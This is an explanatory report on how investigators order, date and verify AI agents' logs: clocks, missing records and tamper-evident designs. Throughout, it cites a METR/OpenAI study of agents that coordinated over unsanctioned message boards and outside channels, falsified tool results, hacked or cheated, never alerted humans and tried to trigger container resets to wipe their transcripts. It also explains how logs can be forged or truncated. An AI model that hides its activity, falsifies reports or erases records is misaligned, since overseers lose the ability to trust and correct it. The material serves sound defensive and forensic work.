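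Neither kind of clock records influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request can get the lower number because the system has no record of the phone call. Similarly, if Dana had phoned a colleague who then typed a command directly into the second agent's machine, that agent's list would still be [0, 0, 5].

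AI agents can create their own channels for passing information. METR and OpenAI found that agents in the July incident also passed information through an outside file-sharing service and Hugging Face datasets. If a log omits such a channel, an agent that copied another can look independent. An investigator should therefore take "concurrent" to mean only that the records show no route of influence between two events.

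### Hybrid clocks and time intervals

Logical counters don't show when events happened, so a hybrid logical clock pairs a time with a small counter. For each event, the program takes the latest of its own clock, the time in its last timestamp and, if it has just received a message, the time in that message. If its own clock is ahead of the others, the counter resets to zero. Otherwise, the new counter is one more than the highest counter attached to that time.

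```
instruction               12:00:02.0, counter 0
first agent receives it   12:00:02.0, counter 1   (own clock: 11:59:58.6)
first agent's deletion    12:00:02.0, counter 2   (own clock: 11:59:59.5)
second agent's deletion   12:00:03.0, counter 0
```

The instruction now comes before the deletion it caused, and the deletion's timestamp is off by 1.5 seconds instead of 4. But the two deletions are in the wrong order, since the second agent acted first. Hybrid clocks keep causes before effects but can misplace concurrent events. They can also spread errors, because a machine whose clock is an hour fast will push forward the timestamps of every machine that accepts its messages. The software should therefore reject times that are too far ahead.

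Another approach is to record how uncertain each time is. Google's TrueTime, built for its Spanner database, gives programs an earliest and a latest possible time instead of a single reading. GPS receivers and atomic clocks usually keep the earliest and latest times within a few milliseconds of each other. A program can order two events by time only if their intervals do not overlap.

Investigators can apply the same rule to ordinary logs after estimating each clock's offset and the possible error in that estimate. Suppose they know that the clocks on the server and the second agent's machine were accurate to within 0.1 seconds, but at first know only that the first agent's clock was no more than five seconds off. Later they find time anchors showing that it was four seconds slow, give or take half a second.

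| Event | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 12:00:01.9 | 12:00:02.1 |
| Second agent's deletion | 12:00:02.9 | 12:00:03.1 |
| First agent's deletion, before the anchors | 11:59:54.5 | 12:00:04.5 |
| First agent's deletion, after the anchors | 12:00:03.0 | 12:00:04.0 |

Without the anchors, the first agent's deletion could have come before or after either of the other events. With them, it clearly follows the instruction, but its interval still overlaps the second agent's by 0.1 seconds, so the investigators should report that they don't know which agent deleted its folder first. If they could reduce the uncertainty from 0.5 seconds to 0.3, the first agent's interval would begin at 12:00:03.2, which would show that the second agent deleted its folder first.

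Happened-before can also narrow an interval. If the server received the agent's report of the deletion at 12:00:03.7, the agent must have deleted the folder between 12:00:02.0 and 12:00:03.7, give or take the server's error. The agent's clock doesn't matter. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) credits Gladyshev and Patel with introducing this method to digital forensics in 2005 as "event time bounding".

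The rule depends on accurate bounds. In METR's test, nearly all the estimated times for the July transcripts were within five minutes of the true times. If that held everywhere, two actions with estimates more than ten minutes apart would almost always be in the right order. But a few errors were far larger, so five minutes is not a true bound, and the order of any particular pair still needs other evidence.

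### Evidence of order in AI logs

Agent logs don't usually contain vector clocks, but some of their ordinary fields do similar work.

Message identifiers are the simplest way to order events. If the agent's deletion record includes the identifier the server gave Dana's instruction, an investigator can put the two in order despite the slow clock. A shared tool-call identifier links a result to its request in the same way.

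A parent link between two spans shows that the parent started first, because a program can't pass on the parent's identifier before the parent exists. The child may still finish after the parent, since programs often start a job without waiting for it. Parent links also don't show the order of two children of the same parent.

Sequence numbers and an entry's position in a transcript give the order of events within one run. To connect separate runs that share no identifiers, an investigator can look for content that one agent could only have copied from another. A long random string, such as an access token, is strong evidence if the later agent had no other source for it. A similar idea is much weaker evidence, because copies of the same model working on similar tasks may well produce the same idea independently.

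The mailboxes on the July message board show the difference between invention and copying. On 9 July one agent created and announced a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own inbox because the board's main list had become too long. METR believes this agent invented the idea independently, since its reasoning described introducing a new convention. About eight hours after that, an agent examined an inbox that was seven minutes old and decided to adopt the convention. This was the earliest clear case of copying that METR's search found. From the board alone, the second inbox looks like an imitation of the first. The investigators could tell invention from copying only because they had the transcripts, which showed what each agent had read and how it reacted.

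The agents themselves sometimes misjudged these relationships. The agent that started the main message board later concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how much its own messages had inspired them. It also didn't know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier.

METR's investigators reconstructed much of the July history by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which is an application of Lamport's second rule. To build their larger message database, they had an AI model pick out the five most important messages an agent wrote and the ten most important it read in each section of a transcript. The model counted a message as read only if the agent did something significant with it. A link in this database is therefore useful evidence that one agent could have influenced another, but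 the absence of a link doesn't show that an agent never saw a message.

### Sub-agents, retries and restored containers

Lamport's definition assumes that each process has a single sequence of events, but an agent that runs three sub-agents in parallel has at least three. If the sub-agents share one counter, the numbers may show only the order in which their records entered the log. A slow command can then appear after a quick one that started later. Each sub-agent needs its own identifier and counter, and the log needs to record when the parent started it and received its results. Lamport remarks that extending the definition to processes that split would be trivial, which is true if the log shows where they split.

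Retries can make an effect appear to come before its cause, even when every clock is right. Suppose the server gets no acknowledgement of Dana's instruction and sends it again at 12:00:05.0. If the log keeps only the latest copy, the deletion at 12:00:03.5 once again seems to come before the instruction. A retried tool call can also produce two results with the same identifier, and the first attempt's result may arrive after the second attempt has begun. Logs should keep and number every attempt.

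Restoring a container to an earlier state is more disruptive, because it can undo part of an agent's history while leaving the effects in place. The agent loses its memory of what it did, and activity may also be missing from the transcript. METR found a July agent that, after a reset, noticed messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. The lost actions can influence what the agent does after the reset only through traces that survive elsewhere, such as those messages.

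Restoring a container also returns the counters inside it to earlier values. If the system restored the first agent to its state just before Dana's instruction arrived, the agent's count would return to three. It would reuse the numbers four and five when it received the instruction again, and sorting by number would mix the two histories together. Vector clocks would also fail, because they rely on counters that never go backwards. The usual fix is to keep a restore number outside the container, increase it at every reset, and sort by that number before the sequence number.

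### Ordering records without timestamps

Forensic examiners have similar problems with ordinary computers, where some records have missing or unreliable timestamps. Dreier and colleagues recover the order of events from other features, such as line positions in log files and row numbers in databases. For example, if two files have the same creation date, their entry numbers in the file system may show which was created first.

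Dreier and colleagues' method puts each source of order in its own "time domain" and compares values from different domains only where evidence connects them. That evidence can be a record that contains values from two domains, such as a row number and a date, or it can show that one value existed before the other, much like Lamport's relation. In Dana's case, the method would treat the two machines' clocks as separate domains, so an investigator using it wouldn't conclude from the timestamps that the agent had acted first. A message identifier would establish the true order.

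The method can also expose a changed clock. In a training case that Dreier and colleagues describe, a suspect claimed to have been watching YouTube videos during an attempted murder on the evening of 26 May 2016. The Firefox browser's history contained these entries:

| Row number | Time of visit |
|---|---|
| 338 | 19:49:05 |
| 373 | 19:47:26 |
| 378 | 19:47:39 |

If Firefox added the rows in numerical order, the times should increase with the row numbers. They don't, so one of the two orders must be wrong. Dreier and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the suspect having changed the clock to create an alibi.

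The contradiction alone doesn't prove this. Firefox gives each web address a single row in the table that Dreier and colleagues name, so reopening an old page would also put a late time beside a low row number. An automatic correction could also have moved the clock backwards. Dreier and colleagues warn that examiners need to study how a program assigns its numbers, because it may reuse those of deleted entries or start again after reaching a maximum.

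They also built a prototype that searches for such contradictions automatically. Queries took up to two minutes on about 800 values. Real timelines can be far larger, so the prototype shows that the idea works but not that examiners could use it routinely.

### The event that appeared too early

METR's analysis dated an apparent falsification to before the main message board existed. But in METR's account, agents developed their falsification methods together on that board, so the event seemed to come before something it depended on.

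METR doesn't say which of its three explanations is most likely, but each suggests a different check. If the transcript was out of order, some results might appear before the requests that produced them. If the estimated time was wrong, the transcript might show the agent reading a message from the board before the suspicious action, which would mean the action came later than that message, whatever the estimate. Somebody would have to read the flagged passage to decide whether the agent had falsified anything or the automated classifier had misunderstood it.

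The date may also be right, and the agent may have acted independently, as a few others seem to have done after the board began. An early date is impossible only if the action depended on the board, and showing that would require evidence that the agent used something from it.

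## Measuring what is missing from the record

Investigators can date and order only the events they have records of. They can't count missing records directly, which makes it hard to measure how complete the records are. They have to infer the gaps from signs in the surviving records or from a second source that covers the same events.

### How records disappear

Most records disappear for ordinary reasons, and most of these leave a sign.

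| Cause | Sign it leaves | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: the program keeps only some records | Totals far below the provider's bill, often by a round factor | Write the sampling rate in every record |
| Truncated fields | Many values of exactly the same length | Record each value's original length |
| Expired retention | An oldest record that is always the same age | Copy the logs as soon as an incident comes to light |
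| Dropped messages | Gaps in sequence numbers; errors in the sender's own log | Sequence numbers; matching counts |
| Crashed collector | Every source falls silent at once | Heartbeats |
| Restored container | Reused sequence numbers; effects with no recorded cause | A restore number stored outside the container |
| Action never instrumented: nobody wrote code to log it | None in the log itself | Perform the action and look for its record |

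Sampling can distort rates as well as totals. Some systems keep or discard a task's records only after the task finishes, so that they can keep every failure but only a tenth of the successes. If 1% of tasks fail, failures will make up about 9% of the log. An analyst who knows the sampling rates can correct this by counting each recorded success ten times.

Truncation can make a whole record unreadable. Postgres Pro's *Log Transmission Issues*, a database company's troubleshooting page, describes a collector that cuts off any record that exceeds 1 MiB (roughly a million characters of English) or takes more than half a second to read. The parser then reports an unexpected end of input with a timestamp in the year 1, so a search limited to the dates of an incident would miss the error. Long agent transcripts can easily exceed a 1 MiB limit, so operators need to raise it before logging whole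 conversations.

The collector's own error log may hold the only trace of dropped messages. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot the Logging agent*, a series of HTTP 429 ("too many requests") errors there may mean that the collector has exceeded its quota. An investigator should therefore ask for the collector's error log as well as the records it forwarded.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and matching counts

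If a collector holds records 41, 42 and 45 from one program, records 43 and 44 are either late or lost. The program has to assign these numbers before any step that could lose a record, because if the collector numbers records as they arrive, the sequence will always look complete.

Sequence numbers can't reveal a loss at the end of a log, because a log that stops at 45 looks the same whether the program wrote 45 records or 60. A closing record that gives the total solves this. Similarly, when the agents on the July message board posted files in pieces, they sometimes included the expected total in the name. METR compared these totals with the number of pieces it found, and the two matched in the vast majority of cases. Some of the exceptions came from agents that had stopped partway through.

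A heartbeat is a record that a program sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. Without one, an hour with no records could mean that the agent was idle or that the logger was broken. One July agent, NEWSIG, built a heartbeat system to find out when containers were being reset. It posted regular updates to the board, and when these stopped in the early morning of 12 July, the other agents could tell roughly when the reset had happened. A heartbeat every minute would show when a failure began to within about a minute.

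Matching counts means comparing the number of records sent with the number the receiver stored. The comparison should count distinct identifiers, because duplicates can hide losses. If a program sends 1,000 records, 50 vanish and another 50 arrive twice, both totals will be 1,000.

Comparing event counts would probably have helped users of Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that checks sign-ins for suspicious activity. *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that some sign-in events failed to reach the product between 17 February and 17 November 2025. Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, still had them. Comparing the two products' counts daily could have revealed the gap within days if the missing share was large enough to stand out. Microsoft told affected customers on 16 March 2026, 13 months after the gap began.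 By then, customers could recover the early events only if they had kept Entra's records for that long.

### The security logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

Microsoft permanently lost some of its customers' security logs in September 2024. In a notice to customers, first reported by Business Insider, Microsoft blamed a bug in its internal monitoring agents. These are small programs, unrelated to AI, that collect log data and upload it to a central platform.

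DigitPatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes Microsoft's review of the incident, which traces the loss to a change engineers made to deal with a limit in the logging service. After the change, if the service repeatedly directed a monitoring program to a new upload address during an upload, parts of the program could wait for one another indefinitely. The program then stopped uploading but kept collecting records and saving them in a local cache. Restarting it fixed the problem, and it uploaded whatever was in the cache. But if the cache had filled up before the restart, the program had already overwritten its oldest records, and those were permanently lost.

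How much a machine lost therefore depended on how quickly its cache filled. Suppose one machine's cache held five days of records, another's held 30, and both machines restarted after 14 days. The first would lose nine days of records. The second would lose none, although some would arrive two weeks late. If the caches were similar in size, the busiest machines would have lost the most, so an estimate based on the surviving records would understate the total activity.

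A heartbeat would have caught this failure only if it used the same upload route as the records. A heartbeat that only confirmed the program was running and collecting data would have continued as normal.

According to Mitiga, a cloud security company, the fault began on 2 September at about 23:00 UTC, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. By 19 September, Microsoft had a workaround, which was to restart the monitoring programs or the servers. Some services had gaps in their logs until 3 October. The affected logs included Entra's sign-in records and data for Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice-president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had dealt with the problem by rolling back a change and had informed all affected customers. However, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and had not been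 told.

The fault also caused Microsoft to undercharge for Trusted Signing, a service that lets developers sign their software, apparently because the bills depended on the same incomplete logs. A customer who compared its log with its bill might have found that they matched, even though both understated its usage. Billing is a useful check only if the provider measures usage separately from the log.

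### The file names missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, is supposed to write an audit record that lists the files it reads for a user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the audit log, and found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing which file it had used. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* stresses that ordinary requests could cause this by accident, although someone could also cause it deliberately to hide what they had read.

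Pistachio describes the resulting log as empty. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Copilot created an entry but left it empty, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the file's name was missing. The last two accounts suggest that the number of records was correct. If so, sequence numbers, heartbeats and matching counts would have looked normal. Checking how often the file field was blank would have helped only a little, because many requests to Copilot don't involve a file. The most reliable check would have been to ask Copilot about a test file in several different ways and look for its name in the log.

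Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would come out on 17 August 2025, rated the flaw "important" and said it had no plans to tell customers. In a single test independent of Microsoft, Office 365 for IT Pros then tried the kind of request that had caused the problem and found the expected file details in the audit record. Records from before the fix may still lack file names, so a log from July 2025 that doesn't mention a file is weak evidence that Copilot never read it.

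Logging fixes can also stop working. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examined Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for the records to arrive. Four kinds of action left no record, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One was changing the settings for the agent's own activity log, so an attacker could have turned that log off without the audit log recording it.

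Microsoft fixed all four by early October, and Datadog's tests confirmed it. In November, two of them were failing again, and by January one of the two was working only some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the fault. Operators should therefore repeat such tests regularly and perform each action several times. If the software logs an action only half the time, one test has a 50% chance of missing the problem, while five tests have about a 3% chance.

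### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

Investigators can test a running system with known actions. After an incident, they can instead take events from one source and look for them in another. METR did this to check how complete its final set of about 1,300 transcripts was.

The investigators randomly selected 100 messages, excluding files, from those posted on the board between 7 and 13 July. An AI agent then searched every transcript for the action that had written each message, and tried other methods if its first attempt failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had posted it, but not the action itself. It found neither for the remaining message. (These totals come from METR's text. The rows of its table add up to 101.)

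Some of the six messages came after the sending agent's transcript had ended, one of them about three and a half hours later. A background process posted that message, so the agent's container was still running and the transcript had probably been cut off early. Two other messages came from a single agent during a period that a container reset had erased from the agent's transcript.

A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty from a sample of 100. If investigators repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true share.

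| What the search found | Messages | 95% interval for all such messages |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | 93 of 100 | About 86–97% |
| At least the likely agent | 99 of 100 | About 95% to nearly 100% |

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. Both are reasonable best estimates, although the sample alone can't rule out figures a few percentage points lower.

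As a separate check, the investigators estimated how long container resets had lasted, which suggested that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they encountered the board. METR considers that figure too high for lost activity, for reasons that OpenAI redacted, and estimates the loss at 3–4%. METR describes its estimate as consistent with the message test, but this agreement is weak support because two messages in 100 would be consistent with anything from less than 1% to about 7%, and both came from the same agent.

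Because the test began with messages, it couldn't measure how many transcripts were missing for agents that never posted to the board, including those that only read it. It also couldn't detect messages that agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board. The sample excluded files and anything agents sent through other channels. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, but METR did not check that figure carefully.

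The test also gives more weight to agents that posted often. Suppose 100 agents posted only one message each and all their transcripts were missing. Those agents would account for only 100 of about 63,000 messages, so a sample of 100 messages would have about a 15% chance of including even one of theirs. The investigators could lack transcripts for a twelfth of the roughly 1,200 agents and still get an excellent result. To measure the share of agents with missing transcripts, they would need to sample agents' names instead of messages.

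Finally, the result depends on how well the AI agent searched. The dataset would look more complete than it was if the agent attributed a message to the wrong transcript, and less complete if it overlooked the right one. METR's first attempt at this test, on its earlier set of transcripts, missed at least half of the matches that OpenAI later found, and METR improved the method before using it again.

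### Estimating what two logs both missed

If two logs cover the same events, their overlap gives an estimate of how many events both of them missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose that an agent's scaffold recorded 400 uploads and a firewall recorded 300, and that 240 uploads appear in both logs. The firewall caught 240 of the scaffold's 400, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all uploads, its 300 records represent a total of 500. The general formula is:

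```
N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

N    estimated total number of events
n1   events in the first log       400
n2   events in the second log      300
m    events in both logs           240

N ≈ 400 × 300 / 240 = 500
```

The two logs together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different uploads, so about 40 of the estimated 500 are missing from both. Random variation alone would give that estimate a 95% interval of about 480 to 520.

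The estimate assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that an upload in one log is as likely as any other upload to be in the other log. This is often false. Shared failures make the estimate too low. If one network failure stopped both logs while the agent made another 100 uploads, the true total would be 600, but the formula would still give 500. If each log tends to record what the other misses, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

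The method also relies on matching records correctly. If clock errors caused 40 of the 240 matches to be missed, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600. Shared identifiers avoid this problem. A third log can help test whether the logs are independent, since each pair should then give roughly the same total. Adding logs does not help count actions that none of them could record.

METR did not publish an estimate of this kind, but its two sets of transcripts show how one can go wrong. The sets had about 285 and 1,196 transcripts, with about 1,300 distinct transcripts between them, so around 181 were in both. The formula gives 285 × 1,196 / 181, or about 1,900 transcripts, which suggests that about 600 were missing, while the message test suggests that very few were.

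The message test is more trustworthy here because OpenAI's two searches looked for different things, signs of the attack and the board's address, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate. The estimate is also very sensitive to rounding. It would fall to about 1,500 if the combined total were 1,250 instead of 1,300, and rise to about 2,600 if the total were 1,350.

### When the absence of a record is evidence

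Finding no record of an event is only good evidence that it didn't happen if the search would almost certainly have found a record otherwise. That requires the software to log that kind of action, the logging to have worked at the time, the record to have survived, and the query to have been correct.

A failed query is the easiest cause of missing records to overlook. Microsoft (2026) warns in its guide to Entra's activity logs that a query may show no results because the service refused it for exceeding a request limit. The error appears in a network trace, but the user may see only an empty list. An investigator who gets no results should run the same query for an event known to be in the log.

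A missing record is stronger evidence that an event did not happen if the event was likely to leave a findable record. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent uploaded a file, then finds no record of an upload. The more likely an upload was to leave a findable record, the further the investigator should lower that estimate.

| Chance that an upload would leave a findable record | Chance of an upload after finding none |
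|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |

For the second row, if the agent uploaded the file in 100 of 200 similar cases, ten of those uploads would leave no findable record. The 100 cases without an upload would also leave none, so when a search finds no record, the chance that the agent uploaded the file is 10 in 110, or about 9%.

The percentage in the first column has to apply to the particular action and time being investigated. A log that captures 99% of a year's events may contain nothing from a three-day outage. If the event would have occurred during the outage, its absence from the log is not evidence that it didn't happen.

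Some actions erase their own records. In July, agents tried to trigger container resets because a reset would wipe recent activity from their transcripts. METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, but the transcripts alone are weak evidence that none did, because a successful reset might have removed the evidence. METR was still fairly confident that none had succeeded, because the agents had put a lot of effort into triggering and predicting resets and had repeatedly failed. Messages on the board survive a reset, so a successful agent might also have left some trace there.

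### What a search with no hits can rule out

Investigators often check a random sample of records for a kind of bad behaviour and find none. The true rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on it.

Let *p* be the share of all records that show the behaviour, *n* the number that the investigators check, and *s* the detector's sensitivity, the share of bad records that it catches. The chance that any one record produces a hit is *p* × *s*, so:

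```
chance of no hits = (1 − p × s)^n ≈ e^(−n × p × s)
```

The upper limit is the value of *p* at which finding no hits would have only a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when *n* × *p* × *s* is about 3:

```
upper limit on p ≈ 3 / (n × s)
```

If a sample of 1,000 records has no hits and the detector is perfect, the upper limit on the share of bad records is 0.3%. If the detector catches only 60% of bad records, the limit is 3 / (1,000 × 0.6), or 0.5%, so up to 5,000 records in a log of a million could show the behaviour. The formula requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to records that a developer chose.

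Investigators can measure a detector's sensitivity by planting known examples and counting how many it finds. If it finds 30 out of 50, the best estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46–72%. Using the cautious figure of 46% raises the limit from 0.5% to about 0.65%. Planted examples may also be easier to spot than real ones. METR's classifier found 96 transcripts with falsified tool results but missed several other cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

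A search that covers every record has no sampling error, so only the detector's misses matter. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had tried to alert a human to the hacking or cheating. It found three to six that had considered it, but none that had tried. METR doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity. If it were 60% and misses were independent, the chance of missing four real alerts would be 0.4⁴, or about 3%, and the chance of missing three would be about 6%. But misses are often related, because a detector that misses one unusual case is likely to miss others like it, so the true chances could be higher.

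These limits apply only to events in the log. Suppose that the log covers 90% of an agent's actions and that a sample puts the upper limit on the share of bad actions among those at 0.5%. In the worst case, all the unrecorded actions were bad, and the limit for all the agent's actions is about 10.5%. Checking ten times as many records would reduce it only to about 10%. The investigators would learn more by finding another record of the missing actions.

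## Checking whether records were falsified or altered

A record that reached the log and survived can still be false, either because the program wrote something untrue or because somebody changed a true record later. These two problems require different checks. Cryptography can show that a stored record has changed since a known moment, but it doesn't reveal whether the record was true when the program wrote it.

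In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a tampering check can miss records that were false when written. They added a tamper-evident log to the coding agent aider, then modified aider's scaffold to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the check.

### The hash chain

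Most tamper-evident logs start with a hash chain, in which the logging program hashes each new record together with the previous hash:

```
h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The latest hash, called the head, depends on every record in the log.

Suppose a log has four records, and somebody edits record two so that the agent seems to have opened public.csv instead of customers.csv. (These hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

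| Original record | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent starts task | a41f | a41f |
| 2. Agent opens customers.csv | 7c02 | e93b |
| 3. Agent uploads a file | 15d8 | 60aa |
| 4. Agent ends task | b7e6 | 2f19 |

An auditor checks the log by recomputing the chain from the start. Record one still gives a41f, but record two now gives e93b instead of the logged 7c02. If the editor replaces 7c02 with e93b, record three fails instead, because its hash depends on the one before. To hide the change, the editor has to replace every hash from record two onwards. Anyone can run the hash function, so the editor can do this and produce a consistent chain that ends in 2f19.

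The forgery is detectable only if someone else kept the old head, b7e6. Operators therefore periodically deposit the head with an outside party, which is called anchoring. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, notes that the interval between deposits determines how much recent history an attacker could destroy without immediate detection. It suggests that a high-risk system might anchor after every privileged action, and a low-risk simulator once per mission.

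Deleting records from the end is easier still, because the first three records form a valid chain without record four. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an architecture for agents that work across organisations and reports a short test of its log check. The check caught edited fields and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. An outside copy of the latest head would have revealed the deletions.

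### Merkle trees and signed heads

A long chain takes a lot of work to check. To confirm that one old record belongs to a log, an auditor may have to process everything between that record and a trusted head. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

```
             head = H(p, q)
            /              \
     p = H(a, b)        q = H(c, d)
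      /      \           /      \
     a        b         c        d
  record 1  record 2  record 3  record 4
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record two, the logger supplies *a* and *q*. The auditor hashes the record to get *b*, combines it with *a* to get *p*, combines *p* with *q*, and compares the result with the head. Any edit to record two would change *b*, *p* and the head. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes.

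A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor saved *p* as the head when the log had two records. After the log grows to four, the logger supplies *q*, and the auditor checks that H(*p*, *q*) equals the new head. If it does, records one and two haven't changed. Proofs for other log sizes may need a few more hashes, but they remain short.

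Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), showed how to produce both kinds of proof from a growing log. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that the log contained a given event, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

The logger signs each head so that it can't later deny having issued it. But a dishonest logger could keep two versions of the log, sign both, and show each to a different auditor. Each version would pass every check on its own. The auditors would discover this only by comparing heads, or by requiring the logger to publish them in one place. Crosby and Wallach also warn that if a logger knows nobody will check a particular head, it can tamper with the events that head covers.

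Certificate Transparency, an internet standard from 2013, applies these ideas to the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can watch its public logs for fraudulent certificates. *Right to History* (2026) notes that the system now protects billions of certificates and proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents.

### Keys that change after every record

An attacker who takes over the logging machine also gets its keys, and could use them to sign a rewritten history. Schneier and Kelsey addressed this in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). In their design, the machine authenticates each record with a secret key, uses that key to compute the next one, and destroys the old key:

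```
next key = H(current key)
```

A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log. An attacker who breaks in after record 100 finds only key 101. The attacker can't run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys, and so can't forge replacements for the first 100 records. This property is called forward security. It depends on the logging machine destroying the old keys, so a backup containing one would weaken it.

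The attacker can still delete old records, although the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires write-once hardware or a paper printout. No design of this kind protects what the compromised machine writes after the break-in, because the attacker then controls what goes into the log. If the connection is good enough, Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending each record to the trusted machine as it is created.

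### What a valid log leaves unproved

The aider experiment showed that a valid log can be untrue. A valid log can also be incomplete, even if no entries were deleted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's log passes its signature and hash-chain checks and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account.

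Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone cannot establish the firm's claim. If the agent sent only three approved emails one month, and in another month sent the same three plus an unapproved one that it left out of the log, the two logs would be identical. No method that uses only the log could tell the months apart. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one email that the agent definitely sent and a complete, independent list of approvals that doesn't include it. The fourth email in the example doesn't meet this standard, because a person might have sent it from the same account.

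Tamper-evident logs also don't establish when an event happened. If an outsider received one head at 11:00 and the next at 12:00, a record covered only by the later head probably entered the log during that hour. But a program could write a record at 11:30 with a timestamp of 09:00, and the chain would preserve the wrong time. Anchoring is therefore evidence of when a record entered the log, but the recorded event time still depends on the program and its clock.

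### Recent designs for AI agents

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every 100 records and publish the resulting heads on a blockchain. They test four attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records.

| Attack | Caught by chain alone | Caught with Merkle trees added | Caught with published heads added |
|---|---|---|---|
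| Edit a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Show someone a different version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final record because no later record depends on it. The test deliberately included that position, so the 90% figure understates the chain's coverage against simple edits, which it would miss in only one of the 10,000 records. But these attackers seem to have left the later hashes alone. An attacker who recomputed them could have defeated the chain at every position, and the Merkle trees too if their heads were on the same machine. Published heads therefore matter most against attackers competent enough to recompute the hashes.

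The overhead is small. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. Publishing the heads for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. Most of the test data was synthetic. *ATI*'s checks, which also cover identity and permissions, took about 174 microseconds per request on one laptop, or about 0.02% of a one-second model call. They were not tested under heavy load.

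Overhead is therefore a poor reason to leave out tamper-evidence, but these designs still have the limits above. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder never enters the log. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measures completeness for a system that signs the record of a whole run and adds a trusted timestamp. The system captured every expected model call and every call made through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models, but only about 65% of all the evidence that the ten test scenarios were supposed to produce, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. It rejected all three kinds of tampering in the tests, but whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

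Few agent programs have even this much protection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A second vendor's model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed.

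### Signs of a changed timestamp

Without a tamper-evident log, examiners have to look for inconsistencies that a forger left. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) reviews the evidence on changed timestamps. Examiners can use time anchors and look for records that are out of sequence. They can also check a timestamp's precision, because some forgery tools write whole seconds where Windows would record much finer times. Windows also stores more than one set of timestamps for a file, and only one of the tools in an earlier study could change them all.

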